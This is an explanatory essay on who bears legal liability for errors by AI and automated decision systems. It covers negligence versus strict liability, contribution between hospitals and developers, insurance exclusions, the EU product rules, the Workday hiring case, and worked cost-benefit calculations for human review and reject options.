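Suppose a removal firm's scheduling agent cancels a customer's booking the night before a move, and the customer has to pay for storage. The firm can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own initiative. It can try to show that the customer had cancelled through another channel, that the software's supplier had concealed a known fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation.

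This last defence, that the firm could not have predicted what the agent would do, is close to the one that AB 316 bars, that the agent did it by itself. Both may rest on the same evidence, so a court will have to distinguish them. The sensible way is to ask whether the firm could have predicted the kind of event, not its details. For example, a firm can predict that an agent with the power to cancel bookings will sometimes cancel the wrong one, even if it cannot predict which.

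The Taskforce reaches a similar position without a statute. In its view, a developer or deployer would be "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on what the system could do and on how closely people supervised it, or should have.

### Strict liability or negligence

The dispute over what the law should be is mostly about errors that happen even though the firm took reasonable care. The affected person bears the loss from these errors under negligence, whereas the firm bears it under strict liability. The Taskforce accepts that, apart from the narrow rules on defective products, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when no one is at fault.

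Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a US judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could avoid it at the lowest cost. For an automated decision, that is usually the firm that deploys the system. The firm can test the system, compare thousands of outcomes and add a pause before a decision becomes binding, while a patient sees only the letter about their own case. One exception is a person who coaxes a car dealer's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. That person could have prevented the loss at no cost, and a strict rule should not reward them.

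A firm also decides how many cases to automate, and negligence law gives it little reason to care about that number. The economist Steven Shavell showed why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a firm's software causes an average of $4 of harm per case (the figures here are invented). A basic check costs $1 per case and cuts the harm to $2. A further check would cost $3 and prevent $1 of harm, so reasonable care requires only the basic one. The firm will carry out the basic check under either strict liability or negligence, because it costs $1 and avoids $2 of liability.

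The rules differ in who pays the remaining $2. Suppose automation saves the firm $6 a case on 100,000 simple cases and $2.50 a case on 400,000 complicated ones, before subtracting the cost of the check.

| | Simple cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per case | $6.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost of the basic check | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Firm's gain under negligence | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Remaining harm to others | $2.00 | $2.00 |
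| Firm's gain under strict liability | $3.00 | −$0.50 |

Under negligence, a careful firm pays for none of the remaining harm, so it automates all 500,000 cases. Automating the complicated ones costs society $200,000 more than it saves. Under strict liability, the firm automates only the simple ones. A court could in theory reach the same result by ruling that automating the complicated cases was negligent, but courts judge how carefully a firm acted in a particular case and seldom ask whether it should have handled fewer cases.

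The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful automation, and under some conditions it does. Suppose clerks who take reasonable care still cause $3 of harm per case, while the software causes $2. The firm does not pay for the clerks' blameless errors. If it must pay for all of the software's errors, switching adds $2 per case in liability. If switching saves only $1.50 per case in running costs, the firm keeps its clerks, and the people affected suffer $1 more harm per case than they would with the software.

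Ryan Abbott, a law professor whom the Taskforce consulted on its statement, made a proposal about this problem in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge the system's acts under negligence rather than strict liability, as if a person had performed them. This would give firms a reason to adopt safer machines. As the machines improved, people would eventually be held to the machines' standard too.

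In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested something close to vicarious liability. A firm that uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper would be liable for the system whenever it would have been liable for the helper. Courts would compare the system's performance with a person's until such systems outperformed people, and then with that of other available technology. The group reserved strict liability for technology, such as driverless vehicles, that can cause significant harm in public spaces.

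The expert group's rule is the best general answer because a firm's liability would not depend on whether it used an employee or a program. The pharmacy would owe the patient the same compensation for a misread prescription either way, so it would be neither penalised nor rewarded for automating. Some errors would be hard to classify, since software can fail in ways no person would, but a firm should clearly be liable for a mistake that no competent employee could make. The rule would not be enough where a firm processes hundreds of thousands of cases and the harm to each person is too small to be worth a lawsuit. In those cases, strict liability enforced by a regulator or a group claim would be more effective.

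### Whether existing law is enough

The Taskforce concludes that English law can generally deal with errors made by software. Courts have adapted to new technology before, and they can extend old rules by analogy without waiting for Parliament. The US law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) reach a compatible view for different reasons in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Courts often judge people by whether they behaved reasonably, whatever they intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that courts can apply the same standard to AI and hold the people and companies that use it responsible for the risks.

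Andrew Selbst warns in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that, as people rely on AI, negligence law may stop compensating a class of injuries that it used to cover. Negligence depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen and done, but people often use AI because they cannot decide as well without it. A doctor, for example, may have no practical way to tell which of a tool's recommendations is wrong. If the doctor acted reasonably, the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor.

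In *Machines without Principals*, David Vladeck (2014) proposes strict liability for driverless car accidents that cannot be traced to anyone's fault, arguing that an innocent victim should not have to bear the cost. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

Legislators have been slow to fill such gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it has since dropped. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability, but it would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output.

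The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Taskforce claims that English courts can find an answer, and the answer may be that nobody pays when someone is hurt by an error that was nobody's fault. Flexible case law cannot settle whether this is acceptable, which is a policy question. The Taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the existing rules develop.

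### Making the software a legal person

Software cannot be liable now, but the law could make it a legal person, as it has done with companies, which have no minds of their own either. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special status as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. An AI system with this status might hold its own insurance or fund, and someone it harmed could claim on that without proving who had been careless.

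More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI systems in 2018. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had set out a central objection the year before in *Of, for, and by the People*, which was that a firm could use an artificial person to shield itself from liability. Suppose a lender assigns its loan decisions to an electronic person with $50,000 in its account, and the system wrongly refuses enough people to cause $2 million in losses. The victims would receive 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost, while the lender kept the profits.

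Companies can also shield people from liability, but people run them, and a court can punish those people or, in rare cases, make the owners pay. Fining software can reduce its errors only if the loss falls on someone who can change the software. It is also unclear what would count as the legal person, since an operator can run a thousand copies of one agent, replace the model behind it overnight, and delete it when someone files a claim.

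Legislators could deal with the first problem by requiring the artificial person to hold enough capital or insurance. But the law could instead require the firm itself to insure, as it does car owners, and the artificial person would then add nothing for the victim. The Commission's expert group rejected legal personality for AI in 2019 essentially because existing people and organisations can answer for the harm. In 2024, Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

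In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some future AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, so that systems with their own goals would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Their argument concerns AI that pursues its own interests, and it gives no reason to hold an insurer's claims software liable instead of the insurer when a patient seeks compensation.

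## How liability is divided among developer, deployer and reviewer

The firm that compensates an injured person does not always bear the loss in the end. It can try to recover some of the money from the developer or its own insurer, and it may try to blame the employee who approved the software's output.

In an invented case, a private hospital in England uses software to read chest scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist employed by the hospital confirms the result after ten seconds. Both have missed a small tumour behind a rib. By the time another doctor finds it, the cancer has spread, and a court values the patient's loss at £1 million. The radiologist was careless, because a reading of normal length would probably have revealed the tumour. The developer was also careless, because it did not warn its customers that the software had often missed tumours in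 that position in its tests.

### The hospital's claim against the developer

The patient can recover the whole £1 million from the hospital, because English law normally makes each wrongdoer liable in full for an injury that both helped to cause. Some US states, including Colorado, generally make each defendant pay only its own share, so a patient there would have to sue the developer as well to recover the full amount.

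After paying damages, the English hospital can bring a contribution claim to recover a share from another party responsible for the same damage. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court sets the share it finds just and equitable, from nothing to the full amount. The hospital normally has two years to claim.

A contribution claim succeeds only if the developer is itself liable to the patient. A&O Shearman reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the developer of a specialised scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The hypothetical developer fits that description. If it built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company probably would not owe the patient such a duty, because it could hardly foresee every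 use of its model.

The Taskforce adds that a developer that has sent out updates to fix safety risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. Withholding fixes would not reliably protect a developer, because it may owe a duty anyway and would then have a much weaker defence.

The supply contract can override the court's division of liability. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. English law does not let the developer use such a term to limit what it owes the patient for a negligent injury, but two businesses can largely decide between themselves who finally pays. The 1978 Act expressly leaves such agreements in place, although a court may refuse to enforce an unreasonable term in a supplier's standard contract. A contract can also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss whatever share a court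 would have set.

Suppose the court puts 60% of the responsibility on the hospital and 40% on the developer.

| Arrangement | Hospital bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The contract does not deal with contribution | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| The contract caps all claims, including contribution, at £100,000 | £900,000 | £100,000 |
| The developer has promised a full indemnity | £0 | £1,000,000 |
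| The developer is insolvent and uninsured | £1,000,000 | £0 |

The developer can have the same trouble with its own suppliers. A&O Shearman describes application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle". A developer may accept liability to win a hospital's business, then find that the underlying model's supplier will accept none of it. Bargaining power therefore greatly affects who pays, and the party with the most power may not be the one best placed to prevent the error.

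Suppliers' terms often require the customer to have a qualified person check the output. If the hospital agreed to such a term, the ten-second review may breach it, and the developer could use the breach to resist paying under an indemnity.

### What the insurer pays

The hospital's liability insurer would normally pay the patient, except for an initial amount that the hospital pays. The insurer then takes over the hospital's right to claim against the developer, a process called subrogation. The insurer's right is no better than the hospital's was, so the £100,000 cap also applies to the insurer's claim.

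The insurer may refuse to pay if the policy excludes AI. Verisk, a US company that drafts standard policy wording for insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These apply to systems that create content such as text, images or code, so they would apply to a chatbot that wrote the report on a scan but might not apply to a tool that only labels the scan as clear or suspicious. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. It was written for several kinds of liability policy, including some that cover professional errors.

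An exclusion that broad might leave the hospital without cover even if a radiologist's carelessness contributed to the loss. English courts generally apply an exclusion when an insured cause and an excluded cause combined to produce the loss. A firm could therefore be fully liable for an employee's mistake but have no cover for it because the mistake was trusting a machine.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors instead. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy might not help the hospital, because its tool had missed tumours behind the ribs from the start.

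An insurer can also pay less if the firm misdescribed its human review. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business has to present its risks fairly when it buys a policy. Suppose the hospital carelessly stated that radiologists fully read every scan, and paid a premium of £60,000. If the insurer would have charged £100,000 had it known about the ten-second reviews, it can reduce the payment to 60% of the claim. On a £1 million claim, the hospital would have to pay the other £400,000 itself. If the hospital had lied, the insurer could refuse to pay anything.

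### The new EU product rules

If the hospital were in the EU, the patient might not need to prove that the developer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Until a country does so, patients there will usually have to rely on the older rules. Software already in use will also stay under those rules, although a substantial later modification may count as a new product.

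The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider how the product keeps learning after it is sold. One missed tumour does not establish a defect in scan-reading software, because nobody can expect it to be perfect, but the software would probably be defective if it tended to miss tumours in one position and users were not warned.

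The patient can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a further presumption that applies if a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how the AI caused the harm. The patient must still show that a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, is at least likely, and the developer can then rebut the presumption with evidence.

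Under two other provisions, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient, and it cannot pay the patient less because someone else, such as the radiologist, also made a mistake. The patient could therefore recover the full amount from the developer, which would then have to seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, whereas in the English example it is the hospital that has to seek the money.

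The directive is much less useful for the decisions that firms automate most often. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone who is wrongly refused a loan or a job by software cannot claim compensation under it. A developer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

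Britain has no equivalent for software sold on its own, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review the law.

### When a supplier counts as the employer's agent

A US discrimination case has opened a way for people to sue a system's supplier when they have lost an opportunity but suffered no injury. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

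Workday replied that it only sells software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims go ahead, because federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and here the term referred to Workday, not its software. Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the supplier uses people or AI to do it.

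Not every software company is an agent of the employers that use its software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The complaint against Workday alleges that its software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge also asked about a supplier that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know, so it would not be discriminating intentionally. If the supplier were not the employer's agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because suing the employer would not close that gap.

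The judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency. Only his claims of disparate impact remained. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

In June 2026 the judge went further under California law. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A supplier acting as an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, so an applicant can sue it without first proving a case against each employer. Employers still cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating their hiring.

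No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

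Workday argues that its customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, so their experiences cannot establish whether the software made rejection more likely. The plaintiffs have a similar problem, because their expert offered no opinion on what caused the rejections.

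The outcome may depend on how recruiters used the software. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* argues that a supplier is an agent if recruiters are free to reject its recommendations but almost never do. On this view, if recruiters approve everything, the employer remains liable and its supplier becomes liable too. However, an agent must normally be under the other party's control, and an employer cannot inspect how Workday's tools reach their results. Chang answers that the employer can still switch features off, audit the results or end the contract. This is weak control, since customers of almost any software company have it. A stronger argument is that the supplier is an agent because it performs a task the employer delegated to it. California adopted this approach in October 2025 in employment regulations that define an agent by the function it performs, including through an automated decision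 system.

Under agency liability, contracts can still shift the loss from one party to another. Chang expects suppliers and employers to use indemnities for this, which is reasonable for large companies. But a small employer that accepts standard terms might promise to cover the supplier's losses without realizing it.

### Proposals to make developers liable

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, that would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, meaning people outside the contract. Congress has not passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

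Under a liability law for advanced AI models, if a removal firm's AI agent cancelled a stranger's booking without being instructed to, that person might have a claim against the company that built the model. The firm could also share the cost of compensation with that company. The law's effect would depend on its final wording. Requiring proof of carelessness would change little, but a law without that requirement would also cover errors that were nobody's fault. Neither version would cover a simple scoring formula like the one behind Robodebt.

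Under a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, people outside the contract could sue an AI developer more easily, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Calabresi's test puts a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, which is sometimes the developer rather than the deployer. Suppose a developer could add a reliable warning of uncertain results for £1 million, while each of 1,000 hospitals would have to spend £5,000 a year on extra checks to catch the same errors. The hospitals would together spend £5 million in the first year alone, five times the cost of the developer's fix. Htin uses this reasoning to argue that a developer is negligent if it supplies a system that nobody can reasonably supervise. The argument is weaker where the customer caused the problem, for instance by using a tool built for adults on children.

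### The reviewer and the moral crumple zone

The radiologist in the invented case is also personally liable for negligence, although patients usually sue the hospital because it has more money. In theory, an English employer that pays for an employee's carelessness can recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money, and the House of Lords allowed it. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately.

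Reviewers can more easily lose their jobs, professional licences or reputations. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

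The usual example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone and was not watching the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its software design did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

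Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

The crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez, the person nearest to it, was the only one convicted. She had failed at a task that research on vigilance shows people do badly, and her employer had reduced the car's safeguards. But she had some control. Watching the road was her job, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Htin goes too far in writing that blaming her absolved the failures of the automation, because the board publicly criticised Uber, and Uber paid the family compensation.

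An experiment published in 2025 tested how people judge a reviewer who disagrees with a machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

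| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but more participants blamed the one who had overruled a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, because the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong generally made them less likely to side with the patient.

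Real jurors hear experts, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. It is also fair to ask why a radiologist ignored a warning that turned out to be right. But the results are worrying because a sensible radiologist would learn from them that, when the AI reports a problem, overruling it carries more legal risk than ordering another test, even if the AI is usually wrong. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use risk scores. They face blame for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, or for the bias if they follow a biased score. People under that pressure will tend to agree with the machine, and then they cannot do the job the firm employs them to do.

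### Whether a reviewer lowers the firm's exposure

*AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), by the personal injury lawyer Rick Wagner, explains why a firm is unlikely to reduce its liability merely by adding a reviewer and arguing that a person made the decision. Wagner distinguishes assistance, in which a person evaluates the system's output and can reject it, from substitution, in which the output effectively decides the case although a person formally approves it. Substitution is seldom written policy. It usually develops because staff have too many cases, or because disagreeing with the system is slow and does not help their careers.

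Wagner's example is a health insurer whose software flags claims for extra scrutiny. Officially, the scores are advisory. In practice, the insurer judges its staff by speed, and they delay or deny every flagged claim unless they justify ignoring the flag in writing. A patient gets worse while waiting for treatment. The insurer says that no employee meant to deny care and that the software only supplied information.

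A court applying ordinary negligence law would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether reliance on the system was a substantial factor in causing it. The insurer chose the software, set the workloads and made the rule about justifications, so the staff's deference was a predictable result of its own decisions. The insurer therefore could not easily treat the software's output or the employee's approval as an outside event that broke the chain of causation. Courts and regulators took a similar view of Colossus, a program that many insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. Insurers called it advisory, but investigators looked at how much freedom staff had in practice to depart from its figures.

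A firm whose reviewer approves decisions without reading them can be worse off than one that openly automates them. Under English law, a firm is vicariously liable for a careless employee but not for its software, so a reviewer who approves a bad decision unread gives the claimant another route to compensation. The records may also show that the reviewer spent two seconds on the file. Removing the reviewer is also risky, because failing to oversee the system may itself be negligent and some laws require a person to decide.

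Whether a reviewer reduces a firm's liability depends mainly on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an insurer's software would wrongly deny treatment to 100 patients a year, causing an average of $50,000 of harm each, and the insurer has to pay in 30% of these cases if nobody reviews them. Its expected liability is 100 × 0.3 × $50,000, or $1.5 million. If the insurer adds reviewers, the chance of having to pay for each remaining error might rise to 50%, because patients can also point to a careless employee. The reviewers would then reduce the insurer's expected liability only if they caught more than 40 of the 100 errors.

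- Reviewers who catch 70 errors leave 30, and the expected liability falls to $750,000.
- Reviewers who catch five errors leave 95, and the expected liability rises to $2.375 million.

More generally, if the firm's chance of paying for each uncaught error is *p* without review and *q* with it, review lowers the firm's liability only if reviewers catch more than 1 − *p*/*q* of the errors. Here *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, so they must catch more than 40%. Careful review may not make *q* higher than *p*, because the reviewers' records may help to prove that the firm took reasonable care. If *q* is no higher than *p*, catching any errors reduces the firm's liability.

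Careful review can also change how the firm and the developer share a loss. Suppose the English radiologist had read the scan carefully but missed the tumour. The hospital would still have to compensate the patient if, as the Taskforce expects, its non-delegable duty covers a careless developer's tool. A court could order the developer to contribute the whole £1 million, instead of the £400,000 it owed when the radiologist was careless too. But if the contract capped the developer's liability at £100,000, the hospital would bear £900,000 whether or not the radiologist was careless.

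## Calculating where human review is worth its cost

Whether reviewers reduce a firm's liability depends largely on how many errors they catch. That number doesn't account for the reviewers' wages, the correct decisions they overturn, or harm to patients that is never compensated. A fuller calculation puts a price on all of these and compares the same case with and without human review.

### Deriving the rule

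The calculation needs six numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the system's output is wrong (in the liability calculation, *p* was the chance of having to pay for an error)
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- *L*, the loss from a wrong output that the reviewer could have corrected
- *f*, the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them
- *M*, the loss from spoiling a right output
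- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case

If nobody reviews the case, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer leaves some errors in place, which cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The reviewer also spoils some right outputs, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)*fM*, and has to be paid *c*. Review is worthwhile if these three amounts add up to less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* > *c*

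The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents minus the harm the reviewer causes. *L* and *M* are averages that include losses to everyone affected, after allowing for later corrections. For example, if many wrongly refused patients quickly win an appeal, *L* is smaller and review beforehand is worth less.

### Denials and approvals at the insurer

Suppose that 4% of the imaginary health insurer's automated decisions are wrong. Its reviewers correct half of the errors, overturn 2% of the correct decisions and cost $60 a case. A patient who is wrongly denied treatment loses $20,000 on average. If a reviewer overturns a correct denial, the insurer spends $3,000 on treatment the patient did not need.

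For approvals, the two kinds of loss are reversed. A wrong approval wastes $1,500, assuming approved treatments are cheaper on average than denied ones. A reviewer who overturns a correct approval denies a patient needed treatment, which costs $20,000. All these figures are invented.

| | Denials | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, *p·d·L* | 0.04 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $400 | 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,500 = $30 |
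| Harm caused, (1 − *p*)·*f·M* | 0.96 × 0.02 × $3,000 = $57.60 | 0.96 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $384 |
| Difference | $342.40 | −$354 |
| Difference after paying the reviewer | $282.40 | −$414 |

The insurer should review denials and leave approvals alone. Reviewing approvals would do harm even if the reviewers worked for nothing.

Counting errors would hide most of the benefit of review. Out of 10,000 denials, 400 are wrong. The reviewers correct 200 of these but wrongly overturn 192 of the 9,600 correct denials, so the number of errors falls only to 392. A manager who looked at accuracy alone might well abolish the review, even though it saves a net $2.8 million or so. The 200 corrected errors would have cost $4 million, while the 192 new ones cost $576,000 and the reviewers cost $600,000.

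Solving the rule for *p* gives the error rate above which review pays:

*p* > (*c* + *fM*) ÷ (*dL* + *fM*)

For denials this is 120 ÷ 10,060, or about 1.2%. For approvals it is 460 ÷ 1,150, or 40%, so a review is worthwhile only when the insurer has serious doubts about the approval. Some approvals belong in a separate group. If the software approves a drug that reacts dangerously with another the patient takes, *L* is far more than $1,500, so a much smaller doubt justifies a review.

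### If the reviewer is worse

If reviewers correct only 5% of wrong denials, the harm they prevent falls from $400 to $40 a case. That is less than the $57.60 of harm they cause, so the insurer loses money even before paying the reviewers. With the other figures unchanged, reviewers have to correct about 15% of wrong denials to be worth their cost.

In practice *d* and *f* often fall together, because a reviewer who changes few decisions both corrects and introduces few errors. If the reviewer always agrees with the system, both are zero and the insurer pays $60 without any benefit.

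An insurer can't estimate *d* from how well its clinicians decide cases alone, because seeing the system's answer changes their judgment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for ineffective oversight, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The insurer therefore has to measure *d* and *f* under working conditions, with the system's answer on screen and the usual number of files waiting.

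Both rates can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose performance depends on how much work they have already done. Suppose that late in a shift the insurer's reviewers correct 20% of wrong denials instead of 50%, and wrongly overturn 5% of correct ones instead of 2%. The difference between harm prevented and harm caused drops from $342.40 to $16, so the insurer should stop sending them files well before that point.

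### If the firm pays less

So far *L* has been the patient's whole loss, but a firm that considers only its own money will count just the part it expects to pay. If so few patients sue that the insurer expects to pay a tenth of patients' losses, its *L* for a wrong denial is $2,000. *M* stays at $3,000 because the insurer always pays for unneeded treatment. Review now saves the insurer $40 a case in damages and costs it $57.60 in correct denials that the reviewer overturns, plus $60 for the reviewer.

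The insurer drops the review, although its reviewers are as good as before and each review would still be worth $282.40 to the insurer and its patients combined. With these figures, it keeps the review only if it expects to pay more than about 29% of patients' losses.

Even when an insurer has a 30% chance of paying damages for an error, review may not be worth its cost if it helps patients win damages for the errors that remain. In the earlier liability example, that chance rose from 30% to 50% with review. The insurer's expected damages would then fall only from $240 to $200 a denial, and the $40 saved does not cover the cost of review.

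Liability therefore helps determine where firms keep human reviewers. In the general economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), liability and insurance likewise raise the amount that can be spent on checking a task, so people check more tasks. If a law requires a reviewer but liability stays low, the insurer's cheapest way to comply is a token review.

Low liability can also lead a firm to put reviewers where they do harm. An insurer that expected to pay nothing for wrongly refused treatment would count only the $30 it saves by reviewing an approval. If a review cost $20 and was no less accurate, the insurer would review every approval, and each review would cost patients $384 on average.

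A similar gap can arise between the firm and its own employee. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI system's output. The worker's calculation resembles the rule above, without the term for spoiled decisions, but includes only their own gains and losses. Suppose a missed error costs the insurer's reviewer the equivalent of $50 through a poor appraisal. Careful reading catches half of the errors, and 4% of files contain one, so spending half an hour reading a file carefully is worth $1 to the reviewer.

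A rational reviewer would skim the file, even without automation bias. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from checking carefully to not checking at all. A small change in workload or software may therefore make *d* drop sharply, when the firm had expected a gradual decline.

### The reject option

In a 1970 paper, C. K. Chow of IBM published a simpler version of the rule for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The paper was reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could leave a character unidentified and pass it on for another scan or for a person to inspect, which is now called the reject option.

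Chow's rule is to reject a character if its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − *t*. If a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For the insurer's denials, *t* would be $60 ÷ $20,000, or 0.3%, so a person would review every denial with less than a 99.7% chance of being right. This is the same as the insurer's rule with a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes raises the threshold from 0.3% to 1.2%.

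The reject option saves money when the system can separate its doubtful cases from its safe ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 denials each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the other half 7.5%, which still averages 4%. Reviewing only the doubtful half gains about $3.2 million, compared with about $2.8 million for reviewing all of them, because reviewing the safe half costs more than it saves.

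The insurer does not need a precise probability for each denial. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system can follow Chow's rule if it knows which side of the threshold a case is on. If the insurer knows that a denial's risk is above 1.2%, the decision is the same whether the risk is 3% or 6%.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) identifies ambiguity and novelty as two reasons a system can be unreliable. A request is ambiguous if some similar patients in the past needed the treatment and others did not. It is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, for example because it is for a gene therapy that regulators approved last month. The system may give a confident answer to a novel request because its training included no examples that would lower its confidence. A separate filter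 that compares each request with the training data can send novel requests to a person before the system answers.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever a case goes to a person. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue that a system should also consider how good that person is at the case, an approach they call learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack dark pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

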